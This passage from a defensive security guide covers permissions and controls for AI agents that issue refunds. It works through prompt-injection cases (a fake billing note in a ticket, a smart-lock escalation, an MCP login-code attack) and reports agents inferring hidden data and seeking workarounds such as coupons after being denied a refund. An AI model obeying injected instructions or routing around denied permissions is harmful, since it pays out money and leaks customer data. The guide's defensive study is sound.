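If two sets of permissions are each enough for a task, the operations they share are enough too. A platform can therefore always remove the ambiguity about which set to grant by adding a permission for only the shared operations, which would be smaller than either set. Until a platform offers that permission, Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the agent's access.

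### A refund rule that checks every call

The shop can put a check between the agent and Stripe instead of looking for a key with narrower permissions. Progent, a system that Shi and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies written rules to an agent's tool calls. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) reports that Progent can narrow an agent's policy automatically but needs approval to expand it. A looser rule prompted by an injected instruction would therefore still need someone's approval. The shop has to trust whoever writes the rules and the software that applies them, but not the model.

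The shop's refund policy fits in a few lines:

```
when the agent calls refund(charge, amount):
    ticket = the ticket the shop's software opened for this session

    allow the refund if
        ticket.customer is verified
        and owner_of(charge) == ticket.customer
        and amount is present
        and $0 < amount <= $100
        and earlier_refunds(charge) == 0

    otherwise hold the refund for an employee
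```

Suppose the lamp's buyer asks for $48 back, and the agent calls the refund tool with the right charge. Later, another customer files a ticket that contains a fake note from the billing team, with an instruction to refund three unrelated orders. The model believes the note and tries to refund $90 on the first of them. The rule checks both calls in the same way:

| Condition | Lamp refund, $48 | Injected refund, $90 |
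|---|---|---|
| The ticket's customer is verified | Yes | Yes, the attacker has a real account |
| The charge belongs to that customer | Yes | No |
| The amount is present and at most $100 | Yes | Yes |
| The charge has no earlier refund | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Stripe issues the refund | An employee sees it, and Stripe receives no call |

The rule would also stop this call if the agent had copied the wrong charge number by mistake, because the rule doesn't depend on detecting that the note is an attack.

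This works only if the model can't choose the facts the rule checks. If the agent supplied the ticket number, the fake note could include an instruction to use a ticket from the charge's owner, and every condition would pass. The shop's software has to set the ticket at the start of each session and take the charge's owner from the order records. "Verified" also needs a strict meaning, such as that the customer has logged in, because an email's sender address can be faked.

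The conditions on the amount and on earlier refunds prevent the accidental full refunds and repeated partial refunds described above. But two calls that arrive together could both pass the check for earlier refunds, so the software should lock the charge until it has finished with the first call.

An attacker can still write a ticket that persuades the agent to refund the attacker's own $90 order, but they could get as much by falsely claiming that the item arrived broken. The rule also doesn't stop a thief who steals the Stripe key and calls Stripe directly, so the shop has to keep the key where only the checking software can use it.

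### How well does a check outside the model work?

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a more general check of this kind in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They work at Redpanda, which uses a version of the system in production, but tested a simplified public release.

One design places software between the agent and the service. The software identifies the agent without relying on anything the model writes, and translates each call into an action on particular records and fields. The data owner sets the maximum permissions for any agent, and each agent's own policy can only narrow them. Under these policies, the software allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a decision.

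Before a call goes out, it can also narrow a search or remove fields that the agent may not write. It can then remove records and fields from the response and mask passwords before the model reads it. The shop could use this to return only the current customer's tickets, which Zendesk's scopes and roles can't do.

The researchers ran 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow with two Claude models and two GPT-5 models, for 3,621 trials in all. They counted a security failure whenever protected data reached the model, a protected value appeared in its answer or a forbidden change took effect. The main results were:

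| Outcome | No data rules | Rules in the prompt | Same prompt plus outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Protected value appeared in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Model completed the requested task | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The prompt made the models disclose less in their replies, but it barely affected what they read or changed. A shop that tested its agent only by reading its replies could easily miss this. When the researchers gave each group of related tasks equal weight, the outside check reduced failures by 41 percentage points, which is smaller than the reduction in the table but still large.

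The check also worked against an attacker that adapted to each reply. Claude Opus 4.7 played the attacker in 20 of the tasks. It caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs when the rules were only in the prompt, but in 2 of 227 with the outside check.

The drop in completed tasks partly reflects 12 of the 71 tasks that asked for something the policy was supposed to refuse or hold. None of these counted as completed with the check in place. The completion rate was 72% on the 54 tasks in which the policy altered a call or an answer, and 90% on the 5 that it let through unchanged. Five tasks are far too few to estimate how often such a check would obstruct a shop's ordinary work. With the check, the share of trials in which a model did the allowed work without a security failure or leak rose from 22% to 59%.

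Hiding fields did not prevent every leak. In four trials, a model worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, a model searched a hidden email field for different words and learned part of its contents from the number of matches. An agent that can search by a hidden field may therefore reveal its contents without ever seeing them.

These results are stronger evidence about protecting data than about refunds, because the test included a few forbidden changes but no payments, running totals or completed approvals. The owner also has to trust the checking software, the translation of each call and the policy itself, since the software will enforce the policy even if it is mistaken.

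### Can the request itself set the limits?

The shop's rule would still let the agent refund a full $90 order when only one $20 item is broken. Sharma and colleagues would say that the rule limits the agent in general but doesn't authorize this particular refund. As they put it, a spending limit of $500 doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when its user said $100.

Their system, PAuth, derives the exact permission from the user's request. They give the example of someone who asks an agent to check a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account:

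1. The user signs the request so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. Each bank's own language model translates the request into a short program. The bank never runs this program.
3. Ordinary software extracts the call that the bank should expect. Chase expects a payment to Citi of a quarter of the balance, on condition that the balance is over $1,000.
4. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure, together with a record of where it came from.
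5. Chase checks the signature, calculates $300, and allows a payment of that amount to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay anyone else, Chase asks the user.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them based on AgentDojo, a common benchmark for attacks on agents. They also created 634 incorrect calls to test it by changing amounts or recipients, using unrelated tools, or skipping conditions. PAuth caught all 634. It let 71 of the tasks run without questions as originally worded, and all 100 after the researchers rewrote the unclear ones.

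"Caught" here means PAuth asked the user, who could still have approved the wrong call. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. The test also took its wrong calls from a list the researchers had prepared, so it doesn't show how PAuth would perform against someone trying to defeat it.

PAuth doesn't depend on the agent being trustworthy, but it does depend on the user reading each request carefully before signing it, each service reporting its own data truthfully, and its model translating the request correctly. A wrong translation would usually block a legitimate call, since PAuth allows only calls that match the translation. Each service also sees the full text of the request. If a service doesn't support PAuth, a company can run the checks in its own software, but it would then have to trust that software with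 the service's OAuth token.

PAuth fits a personal assistant better than a support agent. It treats the person who writes a request as entitled to authorize it, but a customer who writes a ticket has no authority over the shop's money. If the shop treated tickets as signed requests, a ticket asking for $600 would authorize a $600 refund. The shop would have to write the request itself, for example "refund $48 on the lamp order", and by then it would already have made the difficult decision of whether to refund and how much. The idea of signed values is still useful, because the refund software could require the amount to come from the order record rather than from the model.

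### Payment tokens for a single purchase

Stripe already offers something close to task-scoped authorization for purchases. A shopping agent can pay with a shared payment token, which works only for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The seller charges the token without receiving the buyer's card number. This resembles the capabilities that Hardy preferred, since the token authorizes only one payment.

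The permission doesn't match the task exactly. A token with a $60 maximum would let the seller charge $60 for a $48 lamp, and it can't show whether the agent chose the lamp the buyer wanted. It also covers only payments to a seller. The household goods shop might receive such tokens from its customers' agents, but its own agent would still need a key to issue refunds.

### Unclear requests, false refusals, upkeep and fraud

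A common objection to task-scoped authorization is that people write unclear requests, so software can't derive an exact permission from them. Sharma and colleagues reply that unclear requests are a separate problem from overly broad permissions. Even a clear request to pay Bob $100 leads to an overly broad OAuth permission, and an agent can restate an unclear request and ask the user to confirm it.

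That answers the objection only if someone notices that the request is unclear. In one of PAuth's tests, a user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". PAuth's derived rule looks for the first recent incoming payment of exactly $10. If two people had each sent $10, the rule could allow a refund to the wrong one without confirmation from the user. The shop's refund rule avoids this risk because it uses records instead of interpreting the ticket, but for the same reason it can't determine whether the customer deserves a refund.

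Strict rules also stop legitimate work. The shop's rule would hold a refund for a second broken item in the same order, or for someone who received the lamp as a gift and wrote in from their own account. An employee can still approve these. The extra work would be small if 4 of the day's 40 refunds needed approval, but if 20 did, the shop would probably loosen the rule, perhaps by allowing several refunds up to the value of the items returned.

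Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible arrangement, though they haven't tested it. An agent would start with little authority and could temporarily gain more, within limits set by its owner. Each temporary permission would use up part of a budget, with more powerful permissions using more. The agent would have this information when planning its work, so it could choose an approach that used less of the budget or give back authority it no longer needed.

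Support work is hard to fit into such a scheme. One of their example limits forbids an agent to combine untrusted text, sensitive data, and the power to change something or send information out. This applies to everything the agent has held since the session began, so an agent that had read a ticket and a customer's record could not issue the refund in that session. The shop would need separate software to issue the refund, or a weaker limit.

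Someone also has to maintain the rules. A new payment method or a change in the order database could make a condition wrong without any visible error. Millstone and colleagues recommend that each description of a service's data have a named owner, who reviews it whenever a field changes. Many tools don't provide such a description. In a survey the researchers cite, only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular MCP servers declared the format of their output. This work is a serious burden for a company that wants to control hundreds of tools, but much less so for a shop with one refund rule that uses four or five facts.

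No permission system can fully prevent fraud. The shop's rule limits a customer who lies about a broken lamp to one refund on each order they paid for, but it can't detect the lie. To do that, the shop needs evidence such as a photo or the returned lamp. It also needs limits on total refunds in case many people tell the same lie.

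## Where should the credential be kept?

An attacker who has the Stripe key can bypass the shop's refund rule, so it matters where the shop stores the key and which software can read it. The attacker might get the key by misleading the model or by taking over the machine that runs the agent's software.

### Five ways to store a credential

The shop could put the key in the model's prompt, or in a file or setting on the agent's machine. It could also use a vault, which stores secrets encrypted and releases them to software that proves its identity. Another option is a credential broker, which holds the secret and makes the API call for the agent, so the model never sees the secret. The shop could also give the agent a short-lived token for each task or user.

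| Where the credential is | If an attacker misleads the model | If an attacker controls the agent's machine |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The model may reveal the key in a reply | The attacker gets the key |
| In an environment variable or file | The model may reveal the key if it can read files or run commands | The attacker gets the key |
| In a vault the agent can read | The model may reveal the key if it can request secrets | The attacker fetches the key with the agent's own login |
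| Behind a broker on another machine | The key stays secret | The attacker can make the calls the broker permits, but doesn't get the key |
| Short-lived token for one task or user | The model may reveal the token if it can see it | The attacker gets the token, and new ones if the machine can request them |

In every row, a misled model can also misuse the calls that the agent is supposed to make.

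A key in the prompt is the easiest to leak, because a customer may be able to get the model to repeat it. Telling the model to keep the key secret isn't enough. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that a model "cannot be trusted as an enforcement point".

An environment variable is a value that a program receives from the operating system when it starts. Stripe suggests keeping the agent API key in one, rather than typing it on the command line, when connecting Claude Code to Stripe's MCP server. The model can't see the variable unless one of its tools exposes it. A support agent that can only call Stripe and the helpdesk has no such tool, but a coding assistant often does, as in the NordLayer case.

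Credentials kept in files and variables also tend to end up in many places. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found keys in startup scripts, in project files, and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

A vault keeps the key out of such files, but the protection depends on what fetches the key. Petric's *Sandboxed AI bots*, a blog post from the software company Windmill, describes a bot that answers questions such as "did Acme pay?" from Stripe data. When the model calls the bot's tools, they fetch the Stripe key from an encrypted store and return only the results, so a misled model can't reveal the key. But the bot and its tools run as a single script, so someone who took over that script could presumably fetch the key too.

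Hiding the key doesn't narrow what the tools return, either. Petric's invoice tool searches for whatever email address the model supplies and returns up to five full records. That may be fine for a company's own staff, but if the shop's agent used it to answer customers, one customer could ask for another's invoices.

A short-lived token is of little use to someone who finds it in an old log, but a thief may also steal the credential used to get the next one, such as a Zendesk refresh token. The shop can avoid this by having a broker request the tokens and keep them from the agent.

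### One refund through a broker

With a broker in place, the lamp refund would work like this:

1. The agent's software asks the broker to refund $48 on the lamp's charge. The request doesn't include a Stripe key.
2. The broker identifies the agent by a certificate that the shop installed with its software, and ignores anything the model writes about who it is. It then looks up which ticket the shop's software opened for this session.
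3. The broker applies the shop's refund rule.
4. If the refund passes, the broker adds the Stripe key and sends the request to Stripe.
5. Stripe issues the refund and replies to the broker.
6. The broker removes whatever the agent doesn't need from the reply, such as card or billing details, and passes on the amount and status. It also records the agent, the ticket and the decision.

In the fourth step, the broker must send the key only to Stripe. If it added the key to requests to any address, an attacker could obtain the key by having the agent send a request to the attacker's server. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* reports a test of one product, Corvic Security Vault, in which the agent's code completed an authenticated call without holding a reusable credential, and unrelated addresses received no credential. The researchers used their own account and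 sent only read requests to outside services, so they did not test refunds.

The broker in *Caging the Agents* is a "sidecar", a container (an isolated environment for running software) placed beside the agent's own. An attacker who takes over the agent's container can send requests through the sidecar but can't read its keys. Someone who took over the whole machine could probably read them, so a broker on a separate machine offers better protection.

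A broker prevents theft of the key, but not misuse of the calls it permits. If a customer lies about a $90 order and the rule allows the refund, the broker adds the key and Stripe pays. The people who took over Instagram accounts didn't need Meta's credentials, because the support assistant made the harmful call for them. The sidecar in *Caging the Agents* also limits the rate, destination and size of requests, but an undeserved refund can meet all of these limits just as a deserved one can.

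### The broker as a target

A broker also gathers secrets in one place. If it holds the shop's keys for Stripe, Zendesk, the warehouse and email, a single break-in exposes all four. The theft of Drift's tokens shows how much a thief can gain from one collection of credentials.

Spreading the keys over several machines isn't clearly safer, since each machine is another place to break into. A broker can also be much simpler than an agent, because it doesn't need to run a model or interpret what customers write. The prototype in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which checks calls made by a group of agents, is about 160 lines of Python, short enough for an engineer to read in an afternoon.

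The shop can reduce the loss from a break-in by giving the broker only restricted keys and running separate brokers for payments and tickets. Someone who controlled the payment broker could still skip the refund rule, but keeping the key there adds fairly little risk. The shop needs software outside the model to enforce that rule anyway, and whoever controlled that software could already approve bad refunds.

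If the broker fails, refunds stop. The shop should accept a short interruption rather than give the agent its own key as a backup, because that key would remove the protection permanently.

### MCP tokens work on one server

*Authorization* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification revised on July 28, requires an agent's software to name the MCP server it wants to use when it requests a token. The server may accept tokens meant for it but "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens".

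If the shop's agent reaches Zendesk through another company's MCP server, it presents a token for that server, and the server can't forward that token to Zendesk. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the server needs a separate token, issued by Zendesk's own authorization server, for its calls to Zendesk. Someone who stole the agent's token could use it on the MCP server but not directly on Zendesk.

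The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for this ban on "token passthrough". If the same token worked on both the MCP server and Zendesk, a caller could go straight to Zendesk and avoid any rate limits or checks on the server. Zendesk's logs might also attribute the calls to the wrong party, and an attacker who broke into one service could use its tokens on others.

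These rules leave gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a token is bound to one server only if the authorization server supports this. An MCP server that runs on the agent's machine and communicates through standard input and output is supposed to take its credentials from the environment instead, which brings back the risks of environment variables.

Permissions can also build up during a session. When a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server can return the name of the missing scope, and the agent's software can request a new token. Under the specification, the software also requests its earlier scopes again to keep them. The Agentic AI Foundation welcomes this as a clearer arrangement for long tasks that need more privileges along the way. But if the shop's agent gets permission to edit a customer's profile for one ticket, it could still have that permission during the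 next. The shop can prevent this by starting each ticket with a fresh token and capping the scopes the software may request.

An MCP server that connects agents to other services is itself a kind of broker, and an attacker may be able to misuse it without stealing anything it stores. *Security Best Practices* describes such an attack on a server that uses one fixed identity with an outside service for all its clients:

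1. An employee approves the connection once, and the outside service leaves a cookie in the employee's browser to remember this.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and sends the employee a link.
3. The employee clicks the link. The outside service finds the cookie and skips the approval page.
4. The MCP server sends a login code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that gives access to the outside service as the employee.

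To prevent this, the server must get separate approval for each client and send codes only to the address that client registered. The July revision discourages the automatic registration that the attack relies on, but servers that still support it remain at risk.

### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

A company can also give an agent a token for one service by exchanging a broader token it already has. *RFC 8693* defines a standard way to do this, called OAuth token exchange.

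Suppose a support worker named Dana uses an agent. Her login token covers tickets, orders and refunds. The agent's software sends that token to the shop's authorization server as the "subject token", which identifies the person the agent is acting for. It adds its own token as the "actor token" and asks for access to the refund service. The authorization server checks both tokens and issues a new one that works only on the refund service. In one of the standard's examples, the issued token lasts one minute.

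The authorization server can issue the new token for delegation or impersonation. A delegation token identifies Dana as the subject and, in its `act` field, the agent as the actor, so the refund service can record that the agent acted for her. An impersonation token identifies only Dana, so the refund service can't tell the agent's refunds from hers. Dana's original token can also include a `may_act` field that specifies who may act for her, and the authorization server can use it to reject requests from other agents.

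Jones and colleagues leave many of the security decisions to whoever runs the authorization server. The new token can be narrower than the old one, but the standard doesn't require it. The standard also doesn't link the two tokens, so revoking Dana's login token won't necessarily cancel a token issued from it, which is a good reason to keep the new token's lifetime to a minute. If the server doesn't check which software is making the request, someone who steals one token may be able to exchange it for others.

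*Delegation Without Trust* proposes a stricter version, in which each exchange can only remove permissions. An agent that passes a task to another agent gets a signed token with added restrictions, and neither agent can lift those restrictions without the broker's secret. In the researchers' test, the broker blocked all four attacks, including a stolen token and a compromised sub-agent. A default set-up without the broker allowed all four. An attacker who controls an agent can still use whatever that agent's token permits.

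Existing standards also leave companies to rely on their own conventions for describing agents in these tokens, according to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026). That draft would have every token identify the registered application, the person who gave the authority and the agent using it. It is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard, so a shop that connects products from several vendors can't yet expect their logs to match.

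### A shared account or delegated authority

Token exchange lets a particular employee or customer delegate their authority to the agent. A shared service account is simpler, and the agent uses it no matter whom it is helping.

| | Shared service account | Delegated by an employee | Delegated by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The log shows the agent, but not whom it was helping | The log can show both the employee and the agent | The log can show both the customer and the agent |
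| Revocation | Closing one account stops all the agent's work | The shop can cut off one employee's agent and leave the others running | The shop can end access for one customer |
| Other customers' records | The agent can read whatever the account can | The agent can read whatever the employee can | The agent can read only what that customer may see |

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) illustrates the danger of a shared account with the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent can access the human resources database, but the employee can't. If the agent answers using its own permissions, it becomes a confused deputy. The shop's agent would make the same mistake if it told a customer what a neighbor had ordered.

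Authority delegated by an employee would prevent the salary leak, but it would help the shop much less, because support workers can usually read every customer's tickets and orders. Only authority delegated by the customer solves the problem directly. Few helpdesks make this easy, and a customer can't authorize the shop's refunds. The shop would probably need a shared account for refunds, with the broker recording the ticket that led to each one.

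Delegation also has practical drawbacks. When an agent works overnight, no employee is logged in, and someone has to set up every user's connection. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a way to avoid the user-by-user setup. An administrator approves a connection once, and employees receive access through their existing groups. But an employee who never needed a Stripe connection could get one by belonging to the wrong group.

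### Separate agents for reading and paying

If one agent both reads tickets and issues refunds, anything a customer writes could influence its refund decisions. The shop can instead give one agent a helpdesk token to read tickets, with no access to Stripe, and have a separate program issue refunds without ever reading customers' messages.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a similar arrangement. A "quarantined" model processes untrusted text and returns only structured data, which a "privileged" model uses to plan. The paper also recommends giving each step only the tools it needs. For example, the agent shouldn't be able to call the refund tool while it is looking up an order.

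For the lamp, the reading agent could fill in a form with the order number, the item and one of a few fixed reasons, such as "arrived broken". The paying program would look up the price and the order's owner itself. The form would have no field that could carry an instruction hidden in the ticket to the paying program.

The reading agent can still pass on false values. For example, a planted note could make it enter a different order number. Del Rosario and colleagues warn that harmful data can travel between steps even when an attacker can't change the steps. The paying program therefore still needs the refund rule's check on who owns the order. The shop should also be careful about adding a free-text comment field. If a model reads the comments before deciding on a refund, the customer's words can influence the payment again.

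### How permissions recombine

The split fails if the reading agent can get a refund just by asking the paying agent. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes how an agent with few permissions can forge a message that a more powerful agent accepts as legitimate.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates this in a smart home. A search agent had no access to the tool that unlocks the front door, but it had hidden instructions to ask the smart lock agent to unlock the door before each search. Even if the search agent was harmless, an attacker could trick the lock agent by placing the same request in a web page that the search agent read. AppOmni found a similar weakness in ServiceNow's agents.

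In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) suggests finding such weaknesses in advance by counting an agent's own permissions together with those of every agent it can influence. He treats any direct connection between two agents as running both ways, since a reply can carry an injected instruction just as a request can. An agent can also influence another without messaging it, by writing something the other reads. For example, the shop's reading agent is connected to the paying agent if it leaves an internal note on a ticket and the paying agent reads it.

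Parisel's method is theoretical and deliberately cautious, so it may flag connections that nobody could exploit. It is still a useful check for the shop. If the two agents can exchange free text, the shop should assume a ticket can reach the refund key.

Recording who passed authority to whom doesn't fully solve this. Surapani and colleagues distinguish that record from a record of where the content came from. An agent that the shop trusts may request a refund because of text in a stranger's ticket. In token exchange, the token can list every earlier agent in the chain, but the standard allows services to use those earlier entries only as information, not to decide whether to permit a call.

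A token that gets narrower at each step helps only if the paying agent uses it. If the reading agent passes along a token for the lamp's charge but the paying agent calls Stripe with its own general key, the restriction has no effect. The broker should therefore require the narrower token before it adds the key.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent without a permission might launch and configure another agent that has it. It also warns of "orphaned instances", which keep running after someone stops the agent that supervised them, and recommends that a change in permissions interrupt work already in progress. A broker makes this easier because it can check every call against current permissions. If the shop withdraws refund authority at the broker, the next refund fails, even if it comes from a running agent that an employee overlooked.

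## How far do rate limits, amount limits and approvals cap the loss?

A broker that checks each refund separately would let through a thousand small refunds if each one passed. To cap the total, the shop has to limit how much the agent can pay out per hour or day, and decide which refunds need a person's approval. Stripe and Zendesk both limit how fast an agent can send requests, but those limits are far too high to protect the shop.

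### Request throttles allow $9 million an hour

A rate limit keeps one account from overloading the platform. According to Stripe's *Rate limits*, a live account can make 100 requests a second overall and 25 a second to most individual endpoints. Creating a refund counts as one endpoint. Stripe rejects requests over either limit with a 429 error, and the agent's software can retry them a moment later.

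The shop has about $1.14 million left to refund from its last 30 days of sales. At 25 refunds a second and $100 each, an agent could return all of it in under eight minutes. The same rate sustained for an hour would allow 90,000 refunds, or $9 million.

Stripe limits an account to an average of 500 read requests per transaction over 30 days, but has no equivalent per-transaction limit on writes. Stripe's *"rate_limit" error when creating bulk API requests* gives mass refunds as an example of a background job that a business should slow down so that live charges still go through.

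Zendesk's *Rate limits* lists limits of 200 to 2,500 requests a minute, depending on the plan. An account can normally update 100 tickets a minute, so the agent could reply to all of the day's 400 tickets in four minutes. One user can update the same ticket up to 30 times in ten minutes. On July 30, 2026, Zendesk extended its limits on ticket updates to accounts created before July 2019, citing stability.

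A business limit caps the number or value of consequential actions. A few platforms have one built in. Paddle's *rate limiting* caps updates that immediately charge a given subscription at 20 an hour and 100 in 24 hours. This protects a subscriber from runaway charges, but it doesn't cap the total across all subscribers. The household goods shop has to set its own limits on refunds.

### The most the shop can lose

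Suppose the broker allows at most *a* dollars a refund and *r* refunds an hour, and somebody notices misuse after *t* hours. By then the agent can have made at most *r* × *t* refunds, so the loss can't exceed *a* × *r* × *t*. If the broker also stops paying once the day's refunds reach *d* dollars, the loss within one day is at most the smaller of the two figures:

```
loss <= min(a × r × t, d)
```

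If an agent can issue refunds of up to $100 each, at most 10 an hour, and misuse takes 6 hours to detect, the possible loss is $6,000. A daily cap of $3,000 would cut that in half.

Genuine refunds count toward the same $3,000 cap. They total about $2,000 on an ordinary day, so misuse late in the day could cost only about $1,000. If the misuse comes first, the shop can lose the full $3,000, and its real customers have to wait for refunds.

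If detection takes three days, the agent can use up the $3,000 daily cap three times, and the loss can reach $9,000. The loss can be larger if the cap resets at midnight. Misuse that starts at noon on Monday and lasts 72 hours falls on four calendar days, so it can reach $12,000, and six hours of misuse starting at nine in the evening can reach $6,000. The shop can avoid this extra loss by having the broker add up the refunds from the previous 24 hours each time it receives a request.

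| Limits in place | Time to detection | Most the shop can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe's throttle and $100 a refund | 1 hour | $9 million, if the shop had that much to refund |
| $100 a refund, 10 an hour | 6 hours | $6,000 |
| The same, with a $3,000 daily cap | 6 hours within one day | $3,000 |
| $100 a refund, 10 an hour, no daily cap | 3 days | $72,000 |
| The same, with a $3,000 cap on any 24 hours | 3 days | $9,000 |
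| $100 a refund, 10 an hour and $3,000 a day, counted separately for each of 400 tickets | 1 day | $1.2 million, if the shop had that much to refund |

The shop therefore still needs detection, even with a daily cap. Meta took 44 days to discover the Instagram takeovers, and in 44 days the shop could lose $132,000 without exceeding its cap.

### One counter for the whole shop

The last row of the table shows what happens if the broker starts a new counter for every ticket. The agent could make ten $100 refunds on one ticket in a few minutes, then start again on the next. It could refund up to $3,000 per ticket by returning to each one in later hours. Over 400 tickets, that comes to $1.2 million in a day, slightly more than the shop has left to refund. Counting by session has the same flaw. The rule that each charge must belong to the ticket's customer would make such a loss much less likely,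 but the cap is there in case that rule fails.

An attacker can also open more tickets. Since March 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Zendesk has suspended anonymous requests through one of its API endpoints until the sender verifies an email address. That should reduce spam, but it won't stop someone with several working addresses.

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents at one company, each with its own spending counter and rate limit. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per order, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. A price alert then gave every agent a reason to buy at once. Every order was within its agent's limits, but the combined orders exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that amount. With 1,000 agents, they reached 48 times the tolerance. When the agents drew on one shared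 budget, no run exceeded the tolerance.

The size of these overruns depends on the simulation's settings, particularly the price alert, so they don't predict how often a real company would have this problem. Separate limits were enough with only ten agents, but a shop that runs several copies of its agent to keep up with 400 tickets should still have them share a single counter.

In Mohammadi's design, the software reserves part of the budget before an action, then confirms or cancels the reservation. Without that step, two simultaneous refunds could be checked against the same remaining $100 and both go through. Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once observed losses reach the limit. Because the breaker acted only after the money had gone, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit with up-to-date information and 2.2 times with delayed information.

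### Stripe's approval rules

The shop can also have Stripe hold refunds for a person to approve. Stripe enforces these approval rules itself, so they apply even to a thief who uses the agent's key without going through the broker.

In Stripe, an administrator can set a rule for an action, such as creating a refund, and can add conditions on the amount, the requester, and the number of requests in a given period. The rule either holds the action for a reviewer or blocks it. When a rule holds a refund, Stripe returns an error to the agent and opens an approval request. If a reviewer approves, Stripe completes the refund automatically. If nobody approves it within 14 days, the request expires and Stripe sends a notice. The shop's software should watch for this notice, or the customer could be left waiting for a refund that was never issued.

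The default rules for agent API keys require approval for refunds, subscription cancellations, currency conversions, payouts and other transfers out of the account. They don't cover credit notes or changes to a customer's balance, but the shop can add rules for both. The shop can also require approval for changes to the rules themselves, so that someone who steals one administrator's login can't delete them unnoticed.

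Stripe allows only one active rule for each action, so the shop can't use one rule to hold refunds over $75 and another to block those over $100. It could hold all refunds over $75 and have the broker reject those over $100. It apparently also can't have separate refund rules for the agent and staff. A single rule can combine conditions, such as an amount over $75 or more than 10 requests in an hour, but it has only one response and one set of reviewers.

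The rate condition counts requests, not dollars, so the shop could guarantee a $3,000 daily limit only by holding every refund after the 30th, since each could be $100. On an ordinary day with 40 legitimate refunds, this would hold 10 of them. A running dollar total in the broker would let all 40 through, because they average only $50. The shop needs the broker's total for everyday use and Stripe's rule in case someone bypasses the broker.

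### Confirmation under an employee's login

Stripe has a separate check for agents that connect to its MCP server with an employee's login. The agent gives the employee a link to the request in Stripe's dashboard. If the employee approves, Stripe gives the agent an approval token, but the employee has to tell the agent to try again. The request expires after 24 hours.

| | Approval rule | Confirmation under an employee's login |
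|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A reviewer other than the person or agent that made the request | The employee whose login the agent uses |
| What happens after approval | Stripe completes the action | The agent has to retry with the approval token |
| Expiry | 14 days | 24 hours |
| Refunds | Held by default for agent API keys | Need confirmation |
| Coupons | Not among the actions a rule can cover | Not marked as needing confirmation |

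Stripe's *Treasury for agents* describes a similar default for agents that send money from a business's Treasury account. Confirmation works well when an employee is sitting with the agent, but poorly when the shop wants it to process 40 refunds a day unattended. It also doesn't involve a second person, so an employee can confirm their own improper refund.

Neither check would stop the $50,000 coupon from the General Analysis attack, and the shop can't write an approval rule for coupons. It should remove the coupon permission from the key, or have the broker check coupons the way it checks refunds.

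This matters even when nobody is attacking the shop. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, points out that agents look for another way to proceed when someone denies them permission. A support agent that can't get a refund approved might offer a coupon instead.

### How much work do approvals take?

If a reviewer needs three minutes to read a ticket and check the order, approving all 40 of the day's refunds takes two hours. The shop's staff would save the time they used to spend writing replies, but they would still have to decide every refund.

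Requiring approval only above a threshold sharply reduces review time. If 4 of the 40 refunds exceed $75, reviewing only those takes 12 minutes. But the agent could then issue refunds of up to $75 without approval, and at 10 an hour for 6 hours these could total $4,500, so the shop would still need its $3,000 cap. A $100 threshold would give reviewers nothing to do, because the shop's policy already forbids larger refunds.

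The hourly limit adds a little work. If the 40 refunds arrived at random over an eight-hour day, more than 10 would fall within a single hour on about one day in ten. The shop could send the extra refunds to a reviewer instead of refusing them.

### Do reviewers stay alert?

Approvals help only if the reviewer sometimes says no. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people who approve things all day stop paying close attention. The 93% figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite comes from this source.

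A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. If 38 of the shop's 40 refunds are legitimate, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

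Anthropic ran this study to support replacing the prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. Both are reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure directly to other work, but they are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because testers worked under the same conditions throughout.

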